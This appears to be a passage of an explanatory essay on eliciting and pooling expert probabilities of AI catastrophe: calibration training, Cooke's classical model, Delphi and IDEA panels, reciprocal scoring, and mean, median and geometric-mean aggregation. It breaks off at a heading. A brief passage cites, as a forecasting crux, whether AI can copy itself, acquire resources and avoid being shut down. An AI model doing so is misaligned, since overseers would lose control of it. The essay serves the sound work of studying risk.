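Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions, with detailed feedback after each session. Participants improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions showed the same pattern, so one long session may be nearly as good as weeks of practice. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

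Three months to a year later, the same researchers retested some of these people. *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980) compared them with untrained people and with psychologists and assistants who had read the research on overconfidence. Everyone answered 500 general-knowledge questions, such as which of two cities has more people.

| Group | Average confidence minus share correct | Answers given with 100% confidence | Share of those that were correct |
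|---|---|---|---|
| 12 untrained people | +5.7 points | 22.4% | 85% |
| 15 trained people | −2.9 points | 9.6% | 96% |
| 8 experts on calibration | −6.8 points | 7.7% | 97% |

The trained group had the best calibration overall, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspected that this was partly luck. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and this test happened to be about as hard as the training. When the questions became harder, the trained group's confidence fell by only 30% as much as their accuracy did, compared with 37% for the untrained group. The trained group may have learned how confident to be only on questions of one difficulty, so such training may not carry over to AI catastrophe, which is far harder to judge than the population of a city.

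The experts on calibration had apparently tried so hard to avoid overconfidence that they became underconfident. The same overcorrection could greatly change estimates of tail events. Someone who gives AI extinction a probability of 0.1% is 99.9% confident that it will not happen. If a trainer tells her that people are usually too sure of themselves, she might lower her confidence to 99%, which raises her estimate of extinction tenfold, to 1%, without any new evidence about AI.

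Results from more recent training are mixed. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2024), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, had 153 business students forecast American college football games over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more demanding version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence. But *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) lists a study of another form of feedback, titled *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration of Confidence*.

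### The Good Judgment Project's experiments

The best evidence that training improves forecasts of real events comes from the Good Judgment Project, which randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers its first two years. The training took about 45 minutes, and participants then spent eight to ten months forecasting events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Trained forecasters were better calibrated than untrained ones and had better resolution, meaning their probabilities distinguished more sharply between events that happened and events that did not.

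*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives results for all four years. Its Brier scores run from 0 to 2, and someone who always answered 50% to yes-or-no questions would score 0.50.

| Year | Score without training | Score with training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% or 11%, depending on the course |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
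| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These are useful gains for less than an hour's work, but the evidence has weaknesses. Chang and colleagues analysed only people who forecast more than 30 questions in a year. Training may have affected who reached that number, since trained people attempted fewer questions in the first year. The groups may therefore have differed in ways other than training.

Among newcomers to the tournament, the gains from training were 10%, 3% and 7% in the second, third and fourth years. The first two are smaller than the overall gains for those years, and none of the three was statistically significant by itself. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) analysed 214 trained and 199 untrained newcomers from the same three years and found no significant difference in accuracy. A small benefit is still more likely than none, because all three yearly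 estimates were positive.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters recorded which of the course's ten principles they used for each forecast. Only the use of comparison classes, or base rates, was significantly associated with better accuracy. Forecasters may have used base rates mainly where good ones were available, so this doesn't prove that using them improved accuracy. Still, it suggests that the most useful part of the course would be the hardest to apply to AI catastrophe, which has no direct base rate.

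### Why the training does not reach very small probabilities

The Good Judgment Project's forecasters were worst calibrated when they claimed to be certain. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70% of the time, so outcomes they had ruled out happened about 30% of the time. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to forecasters who failed to update their answers.

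Even a perfect result would have shown little about tail events. To measure calibration, the researchers grouped similar forecasts into bins, mostly five percentage points wide. On that pattern, the highest bin would run from about 97.6% to 100%. Forecasts that give an event a 0.1% chance and a 0.001% chance would both fall in that bin, because they imply 99.9% and 99.999% confidence that it won't happen.

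More practice would not easily solve this, because it takes about 3,000 questions to cast serious doubt on a forecast of 0.1%. If all 2,200 questions in the longer of the 1980 experiments had been about events with a 0.1% chance, there would still have been an 11% chance that none happened.

The trainer could instead use a simulated world where the true probability is known, and tell trainees that probability directly. Karger and colleagues proposed such practice for probabilities below 1%, but gave no results. They also warned that a century of research shows it is hard to make training in one subject carry over to another. The closest evidence is from a 2018 study by Foster and colleagues that used animated car races, where experience hardly reduced the overestimation of low chances.

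A proper test of training for tail events might work like this:

1. Build several simulated systems, such as a power grid and an epidemic, in which disasters have known probabilities between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million.
2. Have people inspect how each system works and estimate its chance of disaster.
3. Tell a random half of them the true probability after each estimate.
4. Test everyone on a new kind of system, and compare how many factors of ten their estimates are off by.

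If the trained half did better in the last step, they would have learned something general about small probabilities. Their estimates for AI catastrophes might still be no more accurate than the untrained half's, because nobody can inspect the rules that determine whether AI causes a catastrophe.

### Cooke's classical model

An organiser can also give more weight to the experts who do best on a test. The most widely used method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Each expert answers a set of seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each unknown quantity, the expert gives low, middle and high figures. The true value should have a 5% chance of being below the low figure, a 50% chance of being below the middle one, and a 95% chance of being below the high one.

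These three figures divide the possible values into four ranges. For a well-calibrated expert, 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest range, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. If pᵢ stands for these expected shares and sᵢ for the actual shares, the mismatch is

D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

With N seed questions, the calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2ND. This is roughly how often a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A score near 1 is excellent, and a score of 0.001 means bad luck is very unlikely to explain the expert's poor result.

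An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke adds an information score. If rᵢ is the share of all plausible values that each range covers, the score for one question is

I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

Suppose the plausible values run from 0 to 100. An expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 gets an information score of 1.15, and one who answers 10, 50 and 90 gets 0.04. The organiser averages each expert's information scores over the questions and multiplies the average by the expert's calibration score. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight, and the rest get weights proportional to this product.

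Here is an invented example with ten seed questions and a cut-off of 0.05:

| Expert | True values in each range, lowest to highest | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 59% |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0% |
| C | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0.47 | 41% |

B gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true values fell outside them. If A, B and C put the probability of some disaster at 2%, 20% and 5%, equal weights would give 9% and Cooke's weights 3.2%. Most of the difference comes from leaving out B. He was overconfident about the seed questions, but that does not show that 20% is too high.

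The weights can also depend heavily on a single question. If one of the five true values in A's third range had fallen in the lowest range instead, A's calibration score would have dropped from 0.68 to 0.30 and A's weight from 59% to 39%.

### Whether the weights beat equal weights

Cooke and his colleagues have used the model in dozens of studies on subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanoes. Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 of these studies in 2017. When they scored the combined forecasts on the seed questions, performance weights beat equal weights in all but one study. But this is an easy test, because the same questions had determined the weights.

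The decision analyst Robert Clemen argued in 2008 that performance weights should be tested on questions that were not used to calculate them. In 14 studies, he left out one seed question at a time and calculated the weights from the rest. Performance weights did better than equal weights in nine of the 14 studies, and a result at least that good would happen by chance about one time in five. Cooke objected that this method is biased against performance weights, because leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight in the combined forecast for that same question.

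Colson and Cooke therefore calculated the weights from 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, for every possible split. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. This is good evidence that the seed questions measure something real. However, the performance-weighted forecasts were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones on the new questions. They still scored higher because they were about twice as informative, and the final score multiplies calibration by informativeness.

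For a catastrophe, an organiser might reasonably prefer the wider, better-calibrated forecast, since the worst mistake would be to rule out something that then happens. The studies also don't show that the weights work for tail events, because the seed questions test nothing more extreme than an expert's 5% and 95% figures.

The Good Judgment Project's winning method also gave more weight to forecasters with better track records. According to Mellers and colleagues, it beat a simple average by as much as 60%. But it also favoured recent forecasts and pushed the combined probability towards 0% or 100%, so this figure doesn't show how much weighting by track record contributed.

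### Seed questions for AI catastrophe

Seed questions should resemble the question of interest as closely as possible. A volcanologist can answer questions about past eruptions, but there are no past AI catastrophes, so all seed questions for this subject have to be about related topics instead.

| Type of question | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities | The best score on a mathematics benchmark in six months | Whether capable systems cause harm |
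| Use of AI and reactions to it | The combined revenue of the leading AI companies next year | Events with no precedent |
| Recorded harm | Losses from AI-assisted fraud next year | Harms much larger than any so far |
| Rare risks with known rates | The yearly chance of dying from a wasp sting | Anything about AI |
| Other people's forecasts | The median answer of another panel | Whether that panel is right |

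A test should probably include several of these types of question. An expert who does well on questions about AI benchmarks but badly on questions about wasp stings may understand AI without being able to express small probabilities. Karger and colleagues suggest choosing early indicators that are closely related to the long-run outcome but not to one another.

The second condition matters for scoring as well. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that without feedback on outcomes, people can expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. AI benchmarks are far from independent. Suppose an expert gives ten milestones a 10% chance each, and all ten depend on whether one new training method works. If none of them happens, the expert will look slightly too cautious, and if all of them happen, the expert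 will look badly wrong, even if 10% was a sensible estimate. Cooke's calibration score assumes independent questions, so it would count this one mistake as ten.

### How forecasters of AI have done

Some real forecasts about AI can now be checked against what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants in the 2022 XPT assigned to four outcomes that had occurred by July 2025. Three of these outcomes are scores on benchmarks of competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

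| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four outcomes were independent, this set of results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended largely on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

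Across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the experts were about as accurate as the other group. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but neither beat simple forecasts that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue.

The institute's newer panel, LEAP, also seems to have underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports a 2025 forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems of which mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of them, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

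About a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the computer-checked proof in 88 hours.

A 60% forecast of something that happens is not bad, and one event is weak evidence about anyone's calibration. The timing is more surprising, because if the median expert had spread the 60% evenly across the years, the chance of a solution in the first year would have been about 6%. Most experts probably expected AI to improve over time, so they would have given the first year an even lower chance.

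In spring 2026, AI came close to one of LEAP's end-of-year forecasts within weeks. The forecast was for the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, measured by how long they take a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April. By 8 May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

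Epoch AI reviewed the predictions that 421 people made a year ahead for the end of 2025 and found that they forecast benchmark results fairly well. Most were fairly junior and had some experience in AI. Most were also worried about AI, with three-quarters giving more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
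|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; a score of 1 matches human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

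The group did well on most of the benchmarks but badly on the last two questions, which were about AI's effects on the world. The median forecaster also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from its models to "high", which it did. This record is not directly comparable with the XPT's, whose participants had to forecast up to three years ahead.

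### What the record implies about catastrophe

In 2026, LEAP's median expert put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. This gives some support to the idea that people who underestimated AI progress also underestimated the risk of catastrophe. Someone who becomes more confident of rapid progress should usually raise their estimate of the risk.

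The XPT's superforecasters gave the same kind of catastrophe a 2.13% chance, and the AI experts gave it 12%. A rough calculation suggests that becoming certain of rapid progress would raise the superforecasters' estimate to just under 5%. This assumes they began with the mixture of scenarios in the earlier example, where the same change would slightly more than double the implied risk of 4.4%. If a superforecaster had instead been certain of slow progress, LEAP's ratio would multiply the estimate by five, to about 11%, which would nearly close the gap with the AI experts. However, few forecasters were certain of slow progress.

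The calculation also assumes that forecasters were right about how dangerous a given level of AI would be, and a milestone in mathematics is little evidence about that. Participants in the XPT were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters, for example, expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The same reasoning would imply that they underestimated the risk of a climate catastrophe, which few people would accept without knowing how much the technology affects that risk and what else might reduce it.

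In the Epoch AI results, a mostly worried group predicted benchmarks well but overestimated how much the public would come to care about technology. A catastrophe depends partly on how people respond to danger, and a good record of predicting benchmarks does not show that someone can predict that response.

The near-zero correlation between XPT participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk is a weak test of whether skill at forecasting AI matters, since someone's accuracy on the price of hydrogen is little evidence of how well they understand AI. Many questions also concerned unlikely events that did not happen, so a forecaster could score well by expecting no change. Expecting no change would also produce a low estimate of extinction risk, and no short-run score would show whether that estimate was too low.

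The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute has also had sceptics and worried experts look for questions resolving by 2030 that would most change their minds about AI risk. Those would make better seed questions than most benchmark questions, because both sides have said in advance how the answers would affect their views.

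## Choosing a panel and combining its answers

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Fifty-nine agreed to make their answers public, and the median was 25%. AI researchers in the ESPAI's much broader sample gave median answers of 5% or 10% to similar questions.

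The summit's question covered all causes, not only AI, which may have raised the answers somewhat, but most of the difference probably comes from who attended. The lowest answer at the summit was 5%. In the 2023 ESPAI, 42% of respondents gave the worst of the five outcomes a probability below 5%.

### How opinions decide who takes part

People who believe AI is likely to destroy humanity have a strong reason to work on preventing it, while most people who think the danger is remote work on something else. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 1% and the other 100 put it at 30%. If one in a hundred of the unworried researchers and half of the worried ones attend a conference on AI risk, 9 people there will answer 1% and 50 will answer 30%. Even if everyone answers honestly, the median will be 1% among all 1,000 researchers and 30% at the conference.

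The attendees may still be right. Some presumably became worried because they had studied the arguments more closely than their colleagues. But their median is not separate evidence for the risk, because people more or less needed a high estimate to attend.

Willingness to give a number also seems to depend on a person's opinion of the risk. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has declined to state an exact probability but has said that extinction from AI is less likely than extinction from an asteroid. Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, has called extinction "pretty unlikely". Neither remark can be included in a median, and if sceptics refuse more often than worried experts, published medians will be too high. An organiser can partly correct for this by asking people who refuse whether the risk is above or below, say, 1 in 1,000. A median depends only on how many answers lie on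 each side of it, so a rough answer is often enough.

Other people agree to take part and then leave. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cites XPT dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. If only 19% of a group leaves, the remaining answers still limit how wrong the median can be. Even if everyone who left would have answered lower than everyone who stayed, the full group's median would be the 38th percentile of the remaining answers. There is no such limit for the experts, because more of them left than stayed.

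The commenter suspects that experts who spent months on such an odd project were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so to arguments that AI could cause extinction. Nobody seems to have tested this, but about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. An organiser can estimate the effect of dropouts by comparing the first answers of people who left with those of people who stayed.

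It helps to set the entry criteria before inviting anyone. For their Delphi study of AI risks, Saeri and colleagues required either two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions on AI governance and risk. Of their 272 experts, 79% completed all three rounds. Entry criteria like these make a panel easier to describe, but they don't make it neutral, because people who think AI risk is exaggerated are less likely to have contributed to the field.

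Choosing people by their forecasting record works well on ordinary questions. According to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*, it improved the accuracy of the Good Judgment Project's teams more than anything else did, and superforecasters scored 30–40% better than forecasters as a whole. But the XPT's results showed that a good short-range record doesn't show whose estimate of extinction risk to believe. It is probably best to recruit several groups, such as machine-learning researchers, AI safety researchers and superforecasters, and keep their answers separate.

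### The spread within groups

People in the same group can differ far more than the groups' medians do. Among XPT superforecasters, the highest probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. At least a tenth of the superforecasters answered below the 0.00002% that David Thorstad gave for Carlsmith's scenario. The 29 AI experts' answers were spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, apart from two that were much lower.

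A spread this wide makes a small group's median unstable. If we treat the 29 AI experts as a random sample from a larger population, the 95% confidence interval for that population's median runs from their 9th lowest answer to their 21st. That interval is nearly as wide as the middle half of their answers, which ran from 0.25% to 12%. A second panel of the same size might well have had a median of 1% or 8% instead of 3%.

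The Forecasting Research Institute also found that participants who gave high probabilities for AI catastrophes tended to give high probabilities for pandemics and nuclear war. So part of the spread in AI estimates seems to come from people's general outlook or how they use small numbers, rather than from what they know about AI.

### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Panel members might agree more if they shared their evidence, but in an ordinary meeting the most senior or confident person can sway everyone else. Organisers can use several established procedures to avoid this.

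The oldest is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) gives its core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. A typical study has four steps:

1. Each expert answers alone and writes down reasons.
2. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
3. Each expert revises in private. The organiser repeats the last two steps for a fixed number of rounds, or until the answers stop changing much.
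4. The organiser combines the final answers with a formula.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) adds a conversation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies it to AI:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the same risk model and background material, then makes a first estimate alone, with reasons.
2. Discuss: the organiser collects the estimates and directs the discussion towards the points of disagreement.
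3. Estimate: each expert gives a second estimate. Nobody has to agree with the group or change their answer.
4. Aggregate: the organiser combines the second estimates.

The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking, according to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). In that study, cybersecurity experts saw the hardest hacking task that an imaginary language model could solve. They then estimated the probability that a criminal group with access to the model would successfully develop and deploy malware.

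The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) is a workshop for a small group, and it ends in a single shared answer:

1. The experts review a file of the evidence with a trained facilitator.
2. Each privately writes down a plausible range for the unknown quantity, a middle value, and some values in between.
3. The facilitator turns each person's figures into a curve and displays all the curves together.
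4. The experts explain their differences, then agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.
5. The facilitator draws a curve for this shared view and points out what it implies, and the group adjusts it.

| | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between experts | Anonymous written summaries | Guided discussion | Workshop with a facilitator |
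| Final answers | One from each expert | One from each expert | One from the whole group |
| Main danger | Experts drift towards the median without new evidence | Persuasive speakers win over the others | The shared answer hides disagreement |

SHELF's single shared answer is a serious drawback for AI catastrophe. If half the group puts the probability at 0.1% and the other half puts it at 20%, readers need to know that. An impartial observer who had heard both sides might not know what to think.

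IDEA's standard question also needs changing before use on tail events. As *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Letting experts choose their own confidence level should reduce overconfidence. Organisers then usually stretch or shrink each range in proportion to give them all the same confidence level.

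Suppose an expert's best guess is 1%, and she is 80% confident in a range of 0.01% to 5%. To widen this to a 90% range, the organiser multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/80. The lower end becomes 1% − 0.99% × 1.125, or about −0.11%, which is impossible. Measuring the distances in factors of ten avoids this. The lower end is two factors of ten below the best guess, so it moves to 2.25 factors below, or about 0.006%.

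The question also takes a long time to answer. For one model of ransomware attacks, with ten factors and five levels of AI ability, each expert would have had to make 50 sets of estimates. The researchers shortened the task by skipping any factor that already had a probability of at least 85% without AI.

### Evidence from ordinary questions

There is reasonable evidence that these procedures improve accuracy on questions whose answers can be checked. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright compared Delphi groups with a simple average of separate people's answers. Delphi was more accurate in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and about equal in two. It was also more accurate than ordinary group discussion in five of eight studies and less accurate in one.

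In 2018, Victoria Hemming and colleagues published a test of IDEA in which 76 people in eight groups forecast 14 future events and measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' combined answers were nearly always better than individual members' answers, and discussion improved both. SHELF has fewer tests of this kind. In the Good Judgment Project, working in teams improved forecasters' calibration and resolution.

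Discussion helps with such questions partly because one person can share a fact that the others don't know, such as last year's water temperature, and they can check it and correct their answers. Experts on AI catastrophe can also share facts, but few bear directly on whether a system that nobody has built would escape human control. Success with questions about the Great Barrier Reef is therefore weak evidence that the same procedure would improve estimates of the probability of extinction.

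### What discussion did to estimates of AI risk

The XPT's organisers offered money for persuasive arguments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The extinction tournament*, they also paid for correct forecasts of intermediate steps towards extinction, such as a limited nuclear exchange. Yet Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other group's views in four months.

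They argue that this makes sense if people look for evidence that supports what they already think, especially when nobody can prove them wrong for decades, but would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially.

Participants also gave more mundane explanations. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Most of his dozen teammates used anonymous usernames. Another participant thought written comment threads were the wrong format for such complicated subjects and would have preferred calls. The XPT may therefore have been a poor test of what good discussion can do.

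The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration of April and May 2023 was a better one. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe recruiting 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, who had given AI extinction less than 1% in the XPT, and 11 people whom they expected to give an existential catastrophe from AI more than 10%. The two sides debated online for eight weeks, and members met in pairs for video calls in which each summarised the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

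| Probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything the sceptics had told them. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one increase that only corrected a typing error.

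The two groups disagreed about what would happen after powerful AI arrived, not about whether it would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But when asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median date of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. Misunderstanding doesn't explain their disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

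The two groups also disagreed about a less extreme outcome. Their median probabilities of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years were 1% and 32%, so the dispute was not just about whether a few people would survive.

The two sides also looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would narrow the gap. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would cut the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on average. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that deeper differences in outlook explain the rest of the gap. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived.

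The organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, and most of the sceptics had already kept their views through months of argument in the XPT. People with less settled opinions might have changed their views more, so we should not conclude that discussion never changes minds about AI.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey at Harvard in March 2026, in which 89 people answered the same question about extinction or disempowerment before and after an event of about an hour. Nate Soares, who argues that advanced AI threatens to kill everyone, gave a short talk. The host then raised counterarguments in a conversation with him, and the audience asked questions. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their answer and none lowered it.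 None of the ten self-described experts raised their answer, and two lowered it.

There was no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Still, an organiser who gives newcomers a persuasive briefing before asking for a probability may end up measuring the briefing's effect rather than the newcomers' own views. It helps to use balanced material and to record each person's answer before they read it.

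### Paying people to predict one another

The XPT's organisers used a method called reciprocal scoring to reward people for accurately predicting others' long-range forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes that an organiser divide forecasters with good records into two separate teams, ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast, and pay more for closer predictions. A forecaster who expects the other team to work hard and judge well should predict the answer she would reach herself by careful research.

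They tested the method on 1,284 members of the public, who forecast ten things for the end of that month, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. The organisers randomly assigned some participants to compete for prizes based on the true outcomes, and others based on how close their forecasts came to those of a panel of superforecasters. A third group entered a prize draw in which accuracy did not affect their chances.

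| Basis for the prizes | Typical error, relative to the prize-draw group's average (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Prize draw | −0.34 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 |
| True outcomes | −0.53 |

Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as ordinary scoring on this measure. It did slightly worse on a second measure, which covered the full range of possible outcomes each person gave. But the superforecasters in this experiment were competing for prizes based on the true outcomes. With extinction, an organiser can reward both teams only for matching each other, so neither team's reward depends on the true outcome.

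Rewarding forecasters for agreeing can also reward them for being lazy. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. The three win if they all guess zero, just as they would if they all researched the question carefully and answered 500 million. Karger and colleagues suggest including at least one person known to work hard, because the others can then win only by working hard too.

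That deals with laziness but not with honest disagreement. In their model, forecasters care both about the truth and about the prize. If a forecaster gives these the weights a and b, believes the answer is t and expects the others to say m, her best answer is

f = (a × t + b × m) / (a + b)

Someone who believes the risk is 20%, expects the others to say 1%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth will answer 5.75%. Karger and colleagues assume that forecasters have no reason to expect others to see things differently, so each forecaster's own belief equals the answer they expect from others, and everyone answers honestly. That assumption is hard to make about AI extinction. The XPT's organisers asked people for their own beliefs separately from their predictions of others' answers. This removes the reason to move one's own answer towards the group's, but it also leaves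 that answer without any reward for accuracy.

Participants who predicted others' answers best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source, while the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. This isn't strong evidence for the lower figures, because people often assume that others think as they do. Those whose views are close to the majority's will therefore predict others' answers well even if the majority is wrong.

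### Mean, median and geometric mean

The organiser usually has to combine the panel's answers. At the end of the adversarial collaboration, the most worried sceptic gave a probability of 2% and the least worried person on the other side gave 2.4%. The median of all 22 answers would have been 2.2%, which depends only on those two people's answers, and the mean would have been about 12%.

Suppose five experts answer 0.0001%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 12.2% and the median is 1%.

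Another common choice is the geometric mean of the odds. The organiser converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds together and takes the nth root, where n is the number of experts:

o = (o₁ × o₂ × ... × oₙ)^(1/n)

The combined probability is then o / (1 + o). Here the odds are roughly 0.000001, 0.001, 0.0101, 0.111 and 1. Their product is about 1.12 × 10⁻¹², so o, its fifth root, is 0.0041, and the combined probability is 0.41%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that this method is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds.

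The table shows what happens when one expert changes her answer.

| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 1% | 0.41% |
| 50% becomes 90% | 20.2% | 1% | 0.63% |
| 1% becomes 5% | 13.0% | 5% | 0.56% |
| 0.0001% becomes 0.0000001% | 12.2% | 1% | 0.10% |

**The mean** suits someone who thinks one of the experts has the right probability but has no idea which. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) cites work showing that the mean tends to stay too close to 50%. If five experts each have different evidence against an event and each answer 10%, their combined evidence should usually push the probability below 10%, but the mean is still 10%.

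**The median** needs no theory about how the experts' evidence fits together, and a typing error or a deliberately extreme answer can barely affect it.

**The geometric mean of the odds** averages the experts' log-odds, which *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets as amounts of evidence. Small probabilities therefore count for much more than in the arithmetic mean. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), combining 0.1% with 50% gives about 3%, while the arithmetic mean would be 25%.

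The same paper gives an argument for this rule based on scoring. Under the logarithmic score, no other rule guarantees a larger gain over picking one expert at random. In the five-expert example, the combined forecast scores about 0.16 better than a randomly picked expert does on average, whether or not the catastrophe happens. But this gain is relative to the panel's own members, so if they are all badly wrong, the combined forecast will be wrong too.

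Forecasting tournaments often add a step called extremizing, which multiplies the average log-odds by a number above 1 to push the result away from 50%. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that the Good Judgment Project's best methods, which used this step, were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. The step is risky for tail events. In the five-expert example, multiplying by 1.5 lowers the result from 0.41% to 0.026%. Extremizing makes sense if the experts have separate evidence and each weighs it too cautiously, but experts on AI extinction have mostly read the same arguments. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that the plain geometric mean is exactly right when two reports repeat the same evidence.

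### When someone answers zero

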